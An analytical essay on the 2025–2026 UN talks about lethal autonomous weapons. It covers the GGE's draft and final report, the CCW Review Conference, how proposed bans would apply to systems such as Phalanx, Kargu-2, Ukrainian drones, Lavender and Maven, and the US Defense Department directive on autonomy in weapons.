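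The other ban would cover weapons that target people, including enemy soldiers. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) says it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, so keeping the weapon away from civilians would not be enough. A weapon that cannot recognise a surrender gives no quarter in practice, even if its commander does not intend this.

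The ICRC also worries that police forces would use these weapons once they existed, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. It expects some armed groups, criminals or terrorists to acquire or modify them.

For all other autonomous weapons, the 2021 position proposes limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also suggests confining them to places without civilians and requiring human supervision with enough time to intervene.

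The limit on targets would exclude objects that are military objectives only because of their location, intended purpose or present use. A civilian bus, like the utility trucks in the ICRC's earlier example, is a military objective only while it carries troops. If an army releases a weapon in the morning to look for that bus, the bus may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon, but the weapon's sensors will detect the same vehicle. A tank's status is much less likely to change between launch and strike.

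Limits on area and duration are meant to ensure that the commander can still judge proportionality for every strike that might follow. A limit on scale caps the damage from a mistake, since a weapon that can attack 50 times may repeat an error before anyone notices.

### From the December draft to the September report

The GGE's mandate was to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds of talks.

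The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has two tiers. The first bans the use of weapons that can never comply with IHL, and of weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The second lists restrictions, such as limits on duration, area and the number of engagements. The bans use the word "prohibited", but most of the restrictions use "should", so states would have been free to treat them as advice.

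Even this draft did not ban weapons that target people. It would have limited autonomous weapons to "military objects", which is looser than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature" because the bus full of troops might count as a military object. By July 2026 that restriction was gone too. The ICRC asked the GGE to restore it in the stricter form: "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature".

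The ICRC also asked for a ban on developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC's clause would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way, such as a drone that searches for human shapes.

The GGE adopted neither addition. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that delegates at a preparatory meeting the following week went through what the final report had kept and left out.

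| Subject | Draft, 18 December 2025 | ICRC's requests, August 2026 | Report, 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that can never comply with IHL | Ban on use | Keep | Kept in substance |
| Weapons with effects the user cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Keep | Dropped |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | Ban development and use | No ban |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Keep | Dropped |
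| Type of target | "Military objects" | Military objectives by nature | General IHL rules |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with detailed measures | Keep all the detail | "Control and human judgment", with fewer measures |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Keep | Dropped |
| Legal review after a major modification | Recommended | Keep | Dropped |
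| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Not mentioned by name | Keep the clause that the July draft contained | Dropped |
| Responsibility | People and states remain responsible, never machines | Keep | Kept |

Brazil was not quite right to complain that every earlier version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, because the December draft required only that users understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The stricter terms were in the July draft, so states had little time to accept them.

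### Who removed what

Some of the cuts came before the last day. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch presented a new draft on the morning of 3 September that omitted the clause on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons, leaving the matter to future negotiations. Some delegations had rejected "shall" in the clause because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The draft also omitted a requirement that the weapons be "explainable".

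That afternoon the delegates discussed most of the text in a public session. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia asked to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used" and called this a matter of style. Norway agreed that the two phrases mean more or less the same but wanted to keep "prohibited" because it marks the upper tier of the two-tier approach. Switzerland pointed out that the preamble of the CCW also refers to prohibition. After six states defended the existing wording, the chair remarked that they risked hearing 41 such statements, confirmed that Russia had not changed its position, and left the wording undecided.

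Russia seems to have got its way. The next day Turkey listed that paragraph among those worded with "must".

The argument over predictability was more substantial. The United States preferred to delete the clause, citing fundamental concerns about the terminology, and Israel agreed because it was unclear what standard "traceable" set. Turkey objected that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability, and that it could not see how to hold anyone accountable without traceability. Switzerland asked how an army could estimate the harm to civilians if it could not predict what its weapon would do. Turkey proposed adding a qualifier such as "adequately", and several states were willing to discuss one. Turkey's objection was a reason to add a qualifier, but not to delete the whole clause.

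Other requests made that afternoon also match later cuts to the draft. The United States said it could not accept the paragraph on reviewing modified weapons. Russia wanted to delete a paragraph that applied the rules to design and development, but Brazil called design the most critical phase and Mexico refused to accept any weakening of the text.

By Friday, Le Poidevin was reporting in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that the two countries might prevent any agreement. The Washington Post later reconstructed what happened next from documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to IANS's summary of the Post's article, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document that day. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers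 to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number that many other countries brought.

The Post reported that the two delegations removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch also noted that the final version applies only IHL, whereas earlier versions referred to international law in general. The change could matter outside war, where human rights law sets stricter limits on killing.

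The reported clause on human review would have amounted to a complete ban if it required a person to review every target, because no weapon could meet that requirement and still be autonomous. The December draft included a milder requirement that a human assess the legal obligations that bear on the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The Post was probably paraphrasing a provision like this.

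The public record broadly supports the Post's account, but other countries backed some of the changes, and Russia and the United States did not always agree. India also preferred "must not be used", and Britain and South Korea supported an American proposal to soften another "must" to "need to". Russia and the United States disagreed about whether to say that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". The Americans objected that some IHL rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, apply only to particular technologies. Russia even proposed an addition, taken from the GGE's 2019 report, about the risks of losing control of a weapon or of terrorists acquiring it.

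### Whether the surviving ban forbids anything new

The report still rules out weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. This adds nothing to the law, since a state that uses an inherently indiscriminate weapon already breaks IHL. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the GGE had also concluded three years earlier that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

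The report is not binding, and several governments also made sure that the text would create no new legal obligations. The American delegation said on 3 September that it accepted "must" only where a sentence reflected a current legal obligation. Turkey said the next day, according to the United Nations transcript, that the elements create no new obligations and that each "must" applies to a state only as far as its existing duties go.

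The surviving ban is also very easy to comply with. It covers a weapon only if no lawful use is possible, and almost any weapon could be used lawfully somewhere. A drone that attacks every vehicle it finds would be disastrous in a town but might be lawful over a desert battlefield containing only enemy armour. Each government would also judge whether its own weapons fall under the ban, a question that a ban normally settles in advance.

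The deleted clause on effects would have restricted more, because it concerned the circumstances of each use. It would have prohibited a commander from releasing that drone near a town without being able to anticipate what it would hit, even if the drone was lawful in the desert. Brazil considers this rule part of existing IHL and criticised the report for failing to recognise it. The United States had said that the clause overlapped with others and needed significant changes. If Brazil is right, the deletion did not legalise anything, but a future investigator will have to derive the rule from general principles instead of citing a sentence about autonomous weapons.

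Two other provisions would have gone further than the general law on the conduct of attacks. The clause on manufacture and transfer would have applied to factories and arms dealers as well as commanders. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would have changed the law most, because IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers and does not explicitly require a human to select each target.

The report still has some value. Russia and the United States have now accepted a text under which complying with the law of armed conflict requires control and human judgment, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They will find it harder to argue that good enough software could comply by itself. It is less clear how much control they have accepted. Russia says that each state should choose its own forms of control, and Turkey says that the text does not require constant direct control over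 a weapon.

### What the agreed definition covers

The GGE also agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, which states had failed to do for more than a decade. The report calls this a working characterization so that later negotiators can change it. It describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

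Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, finds two parts of this unclear. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. On that reading, a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that "operating together" means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is closest may fire. Different machines may do these jobs an hour later, so it is hard to say in advance which machines make up the weapon.

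Sari's other concern is the word "capable". Read literally, it could cover sensors and computers that are not weapons but might contribute to an autonomous attack. Countries that have joined the First Additional Protocol might then have to review the legality of each one as part of a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but says it is unclear whether the GGE intended it.

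Before the GGE adopted the report, the chair read out an agreed understanding that settles some other points, including that a system's capabilities matter rather than what its makers designed it for or what it mainly does. This helps with weapons that have both supervised and autonomous modes, since an inspector only needs to know that the autonomous mode exists, not whether the crew ever uses it.

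The chair also distinguished between a particular group of targets, such as a formation that the attackers have chosen themselves, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. The weapon counts as autonomous only in the second case. The US directive makes a very similar distinction. People could still disagree about how large or scattered a formation can be and still count as a particular group.

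The definition still excludes decision-support systems. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the earlier rolling text also excluded them. The same computer could therefore be part of an autonomous weapon when it sends a target straight to a launcher, but fall outside the rules when it sends the target to an officer for approval.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

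The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference for a decision. By then 70 of the Convention's 128 parties supported negotiations on binding rules, but the conference did not agree to them. According to the legal news service Jurist, it ended on 21 November with a mandate for the GGE to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

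Austria was among seven countries that led the push for a protocol. In September it had warned that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing. It had also said that the report fell well below its expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to negotiate on the basis of the report, because it feared that each country would otherwise interpret the law in its own way.

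Russia argued that existing law is enough. At the September meeting it said that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. In November it also raised procedural objections. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. It had suggested a multi-year mandate, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. In September, Turkey opposed treating the GGE's work even as a step towards a binding instrument. It also rejected any duty to share source code or training data, which would make it difficult to verify compliance.

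China and Britain took less definite positions. China told the September meeting that it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that built on it, but did not call for a treaty. A year earlier, Britain had not joined the 42 states, including France and Germany, that declared the draft ready for negotiation. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, criticised Britain's silence. The group also predicted that Russia, the United States or others might well veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument, which is more or less what happened.

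The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views have some merit. The GGE's earlier task was to list elements, and it now has to draft an instrument. But the countries that opposed a treaty have made no concessions on the instrument's legal form, and they will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028 as they did in 2026.

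### How consensus shapes the text, and the alternatives

Under the CCW's consensus rule, one determined party can block a decision that the other 127 want. This affects the wording long before any final vote. A clause survives only if every government can accept it, and sceptical governments most easily accept wording that restates law already binding on them. When two groups reject each other's verb, as with "shall" and "should", the easiest solution is to use neither.

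The deadline made this worse for supporters of strong rules, who needed a report to ask for negotiations in November. Governments content with existing law would lose little if the talks failed. Norway described the draft of 3 September as a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept anything weaker, but it accepted a weaker text the next day.

States do not need a veto to avoid being bound, because each chooses which CCW protocols to join. Russia and the United States could have let the others write a protocol and then declined to join it. They presumably still care about its content because a treaty could make certain weapons disreputable, influence allies and arms buyers, and affect how courts interpret the general law.

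The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the important military powers in the negotiations. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build and use these weapons did not join it. South Africa wants negotiations on binding rules but warned against moving them elsewhere, since competing forums could deepen divisions between states.

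Panama raised a possible route within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of the parties can require a conference on a new protocol, so the 70 supporters could in principle call one without the consent of Russia or the United States. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the Convention, by consensus, so the supporters might be unable to complete the negotiations.

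The UN General Assembly decides by majority. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 15 states abstained. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to three. Willing states could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as some did for the ban on anti-personnel mines.

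Either route would allow supporters to restore the lost clauses and add the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people. The resulting treaty would probably not include Russia or the United States, at least at first. A ban on targeting people may be worth adopting without them, because even a partial treaty could close some factories and markets to cheap anti-personnel weapons. Rules on how commanders use autonomous weapons protect civilians only if the armies that have the weapons follow them, so leaving those armies out would weaken such rules much more than it would weaken a ban.

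## Whether the proposed bans reach five systems already in use

Any treaty on autonomous weapons will have to deal with weapons that armies already own. Supporters of prohibition have proposed three main bans. The broadest, roughly what the campaign wanted in 2013, would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. The ICRC has proposed two narrower bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose effects their users cannot foresee. None of the three is law. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency whose account appears in Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), says Russia insisted on removing even the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the GGE's new mandate.

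The table shows how each version applies to five systems. The assessments use the GGE's approach of judging a weapon by its capabilities rather than by the mode its crew uses.

| System | Ban on all weapons that select and engage alone | Ban on those that target people | Ban on those with unpredictable effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harpy radar hunter | Banned | Allowed | Depends on the area and time |
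| Kargu-2 drone | Banned if it can strike autonomously, which its maker denies | Banned on the same condition | Unclear without test results |
| Ukrainian drones that finish an attack alone | Allowed if a pilot has to choose the target, banned if the drone can find its own | Banned only if the drone can search for people | Unclear for drones that find their own targets |
| Lavender target list | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

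### Old weapons that a broad ban would cover

The Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radars, which American and allied warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The radars detect and track approaching objects, and a computer uses each object's speed and course to determine whether it threatens the ship. In automatic mode, the gun then fires without human approval. The crew choose when to use that mode and can stop the gun, but they have little time to do so because a missile flying near the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about six seconds.

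In January 2024, according to American officials, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, material that ships release to confuse radar, and several rounds accidentally hit the battleship that had released it.

The broad ban covers the Phalanx because no human chooses which missile it shoots at. The ICRC's bans do not cover it. It targets objects, although a piloted aircraft on the wrong course could match the same profile. The 1991 accident shows that it makes mistakes, but its range is short and its crew know what kind of object triggers it, so they can usually judge when automatic mode is safe.

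The ICRC meant its bans to have this result. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it told the GGE that armies mostly use autonomous weapons against military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. It considered its proposals consistent with that practice.

A navy that obeyed the broad ban would have to bring a person back into the decision during those six seconds. That person would probably approve whatever the computer flagged, because hesitating could mean losing the ship. Neither the dignity argument nor the fear of cheap mass killing gives much reason to require this for a gun that weighs several tonnes and shoots at missiles.

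Drafters could exempt such guns, but they would need to word the exemption carefully. An exemption for "defensive" weapons, like the one implied in the 2015 open letter, depends on how the owner describes the mission, and an air force that destroys radars to protect its bombers could call the Harpy defensive. An exemption for supervised weapons would cover almost any weapon with a stop button. Exempting weapons by target, such as incoming missiles and shells, seems safer. Even then, a broad ban might cover more than its supporters intend. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that critics think the American definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, and the GGE's wording is very similar.

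The Harpy is a harder case under the ban on unpredictable effects. It dates from the 1980s. Soldiers launch it from the ground, and it can circle over an area for up to nine hours. This helps because radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid attracting such weapons. The manufacturer advertises the Harpy as an autonomous weapon. Far more is publicly known about its design than about particular strikes.

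Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that such older weapons behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. This is true of the Harpy's trigger, a radar signal that matches its library. But the ICRC's ban concerns effects, which depend on what is next to the radar when the Harpy arrives. A commander can foresee the effects well enough when releasing it for an hour over a strip of desert that scouts have just searched, but not when releasing it for nine hours over the edge of a city, where the enemy may park a mobile radar beside a hospital in the meantime. For the Harpy, the ban therefore works as a restriction on area and time.

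The ban on targeting people would allow the Harpy in both places because the radar, rather than its crew, triggers the attack. The attack may well kill the crew too.

### The Kargu-2 and what happened in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. It became famous because of two sentences in a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which the Tripoli government's forces drove back Khalifa Haftar's. It wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

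The report doesn't establish the newspapers' claim that a robot had hunted humans on its own for the first time. Its use of "or" leaves unclear which weapon attacked which convoy, and "programmed to attack" describes what the weapon could do without a link, not whether the link was down. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that these weapons killed anyone. Jack McDonald of King's College London, in an article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints, said that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, so it is difficult to attribute casualties to any one system. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, however, thought the report heavily implied autonomous use.

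The maker, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, 2021). But STM's publicity described onboard machine-learning software that could respond to stationary or moving targets, such as vehicles and people.

If the denial is right, the Kargu-2 is a remotely operated weapon and none of the three bans applies. If the publicity is right, the broad ban and the ban on targeting people both apply. The second would apply even if the drones in Libya attacked only trucks, because the ICRC's version covers weapons "designed or used" to apply force to persons. Kallenborn observes that the drone looks the same from outside in either mode. An inspector would need the software or the flight records to tell which mode it was in, and Turkey has rejected any duty to share source code.

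The ban on unpredictable effects requires different evidence. Kallenborn warned in 2021 that image recognition was brittle and might mistake a child for a soldier, and said nobody knew how often such errors would occur in real use. Recognition software has improved since then, but the relevant figure is still this drone's error rate in the places where an army wants to use it. STM or its customers may have measured that, though other governments would have to trust their results.

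### Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone

Radio jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and an attack drone shortly before impact, so Ukraine has let drones complete the approach themselves. In the simplest version, the pilot flies towards a target and marks it on the screen, then software follows that shape in the camera image and steers the drone into it. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, puts the length of this final phase at several hundred metres.

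According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), some longer-range drones find their way without satellite navigation by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. Near the end of the flight, software analyses live video to recognise military equipment and adjusts the strike.

The evidence on numbers is patchy but points to very rapid growth. A study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counted about 10,000 drones with autonomous final approach, or about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, and cautioned that there might be many more (reported in Breaking Defense, March 2025). Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or around a million, to have AI guidance, but this goal doesn't show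 how many arrived. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on medium-range fixed-wing drones.

The most recent figure is for the Hornet, a munition with a range of more than 200 km. An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The source did not give a success rate.

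Bondar's study estimated that a guided drone was three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remotely controlled one. Some soldiers' experience supports this. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that a strike on an apparent tank about 20 km away would have been impossible without the guidance. But another pilot, Bohdan, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on vehicles moving over rough ground.

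Bohdan's complaint doesn't contradict Bondar's figure, because guidance can raise the hit rate overall and still do badly against moving vehicles. How the bans apply depends on who finds the target. When a pilot marks a tank, a human has selected it, and the drone is no more autonomous than a missile that homes on a chosen aircraft. Losing the radio link doesn't change this, though it means nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up, just as an artillery crew can't recall a shell.

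The proposed bans probably do not reach most Ukrainian drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. The Hornet may be an exception, since Janes describes its optical system as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. If "detection" means that the Hornet can search an area for a certain type of vehicle and attack one, the broad ban covers it, even on flights when a pilot chooses the target. A software update could therefore bring thousands of drones under the ban without visibly changing them.

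An intermediate case arises when a drone loses sight of the marked truck behind trees and then locks on to a truck that comes out the other side. The pilot chose the first truck, but if the second is a different vehicle, the software chose it, although no one intended that. A treaty could deal with this by making it a condition of use that the drone break off once it loses its target.

The ban on targeting people would prohibit a drone that searches for soldiers but would not cover one that searches only for tanks. The published hit rates are of limited help in applying the ban on unpredictable effects. They show how often a drone reaches its intended target, but a commander also needs to know what happens when it doesn't. A drone that misses and lands in a field is much less of a problem than one that misses a military truck and hits a civilian one.

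### Lavender and approval in seconds

Lavender is an Israeli system that rates people and has no camera or warhead. Almost everything public about how the army used it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call in 2024. They said the software compared data on almost everyone in Gaza with the characteristics of known militants and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims.

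The officers said the army knew that Lavender was only about 90% accurate in identifying militants. If that means one in ten people on the list was not a militant, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were misidentified. One officer quoted in +972 Magazine's *Lavender* said that humans often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch very few of the errors, because a civilian man would pass it.

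The Israeli military disputes the officers' account. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it replied that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The two accounts could both be accurate, since the military was describing its rule and the officers were describing what they did. Either way, there is stronger evidence that the system exists than for the number of seconds.

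None of the three bans reaches Lavender. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says that Israel is not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. A human approves the name, and other humans plan and carry out the strike. The ban on targeting people applies only to autonomous weapons, so it would prohibit a drone from picking out one soldier in an empty trench but would not cover software that lists tens of thousands of people for bombing. The ban on unpredictable effects also applies only to autonomous weapons.

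Drafters could try to close this loophole by treating nominal approval as no approval. *Losing Humanity* did something similar when it counted weapons with merely nominal supervision as fully autonomous. But an investigator would then have to prove how an officer reached a decision, and any army could respond by adding a form to fill in. "Autonomous" is a poor test here because the defect lies in the quality of the approval. A rule that addressed this would specify what the approver has to check, with what evidence and how much time, and would apply to any source of targets, including a human informant.

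Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a test that reverses most of the results in the table. They would require closer oversight of any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises. The test covers Lavender but not the Harpy, which uses a fixed library of signals. They don't propose banning the systems it covers, and it would be hard to justify banning every program that helps an analyst sort photographs.

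### What is known about AI-assisted targeting in Iran

A similar arrangement was used on a larger scale in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained at a conference in March how the Maven Smart System works. The system combines radar, images and intercepted communications into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to attack a given target, and suggests weapons and routes. A commander can identify a target and order a strike on it within the same program. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials have not said how many of these targets Maven proposed or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

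Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) says it is not quite right to call the whole system Claude-based, since the chatbot is one part of the larger Maven system.

The campaign's worst known error came on its first day, when missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes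 on a Revolutionary Guard base. The school was fewer than 100 yards from that base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

What went wrong inside the military is known only from unnamed sources. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the probable cause was human error with outdated data, not new technology. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen in systems that did not share information. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which summarises that report, also quotes the retired general David Petraeus as believing that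 a human made the final decision, which is plausible but was his own assessment. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines blaming humans or AI suggest. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software put an old record on the list, and people did not question the record because they trusted the software. That would be automation bias as well as human error. Maven would still fall outside all three bans for the same reason Lavender does.

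More time might not have saved the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. A ten-minute minimum per target would have helped only if the reviewer had used the time to check something other than the incorrect record. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, Maven now flags inconsistencies in the intelligence, and analysts use more public information about civilian activity. But Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's main intelligence databases, so a person has to do that before the next strike.

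## The United States rule of approval and human judgment

The United States has regulated its own autonomous weapons since 2012 without banning any class of them. Its rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon issued in the same month as *Losing Humanity* and revised in January 2023. The directive sets standards for design and testing, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons before development and again before use.

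### From proposal to battlefield

The US Department of Defense directive covers guided munitions, armed drones and other autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon, which probably includes Maven.

Every weapon covered by the US rule must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not define "appropriate". For a missile-defence gun, it may be enough for the crew to decide when to switch on automatic mode, while an attack near a town presumably calls for more. "Judgment" is also a looser requirement than "control". A commander who releases a radar-hunting weapon over empty desert has exercised judgment, even if nobody can control the weapon afterwards.

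More concretely, the directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else to break off or request further operator input. The requirement resembles the ICRC's proposed limits on duration and area, except that the directive sets no maximum for either.

Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work. Before the weapon enters service, the Pentagon also needs evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

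The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so it doesn't require the lowest possible risk. This standard is close to Simpson and Müller's idea of a tolerance level, but they wanted regulators to set that level, while under the directive the military that wants the weapon sets it.

Some autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Early research needs neither. The first review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before approving the weapon for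 fielding, the three officials need test results, a completed legal review and a demonstration that trained operators can exercise judgment over the weapon in practice.

Whether a weapon needs these reviews depends mainly on who supervises it and what it attacks.

| Weapon, if the US military wanted it | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes on a tank its pilot has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
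| Phalanx gun on a crewed ship | No | An operator supervises it, and it defends the ship against incoming missiles |
| Microwave device that stalls truck engines by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Radar hunter like the Harpy | Yes | It attacks without supervision |
| Sentry gun that fires at intruders by itself while a guard watches | Yes | It targets people |

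The directive's exemptions for autonomous weapons do not cover any that target people. It therefore singles out much the same weapons as the ICRC does, but it allows three officials to approve weapons that the ICRC would prohibit.

An approval no longer holds if engineers substantially change the weapon's algorithms, or if the military substantially changes its mission, setting or targets. The officials then have to review the weapon again. The United States therefore already requires more at home than it would have under the clause on modified weapons that it refused to accept in Geneva.

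In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews. The testing duties and the design standard still apply. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver and doesn't define "urgent".

### The case for approval and the case against it

Anyone drafting a ban has to describe the forbidden weapon in advance. Reviewers can instead examine a particular weapon for a particular job, then approve it, refuse it or ask for more tests. The Pentagon can also revise its procedure without persuading 127 other governments. In 2023 Lawfare welcomed the revised directive as a step towards balancing the speed of adoption with safety and ethics.

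According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar with Matt Mande, it takes three to six people to fly one small attack drone to its target in Ukraine, and most drones become useless if jamming cuts the radio link. An army that expects to use thousands of drones against a capable enemy therefore has an obvious reason to keep autonomy available.

Bondar and Mande also point to Russia, which they say is fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. They argue that the United States can't match this by deliberating. But they also write that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. This is a good reason to keep testing autonomous weapons, which they recommend doing in American exercises, but a weaker reason to send them into combat sooner.

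The most serious objection to the directive is that outsiders can't tell whether it works. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no project had needed a review, the military had designed its weapons to fit the exemptions, or officials had approved some in secret. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, and they would lead to very different views of the rule.

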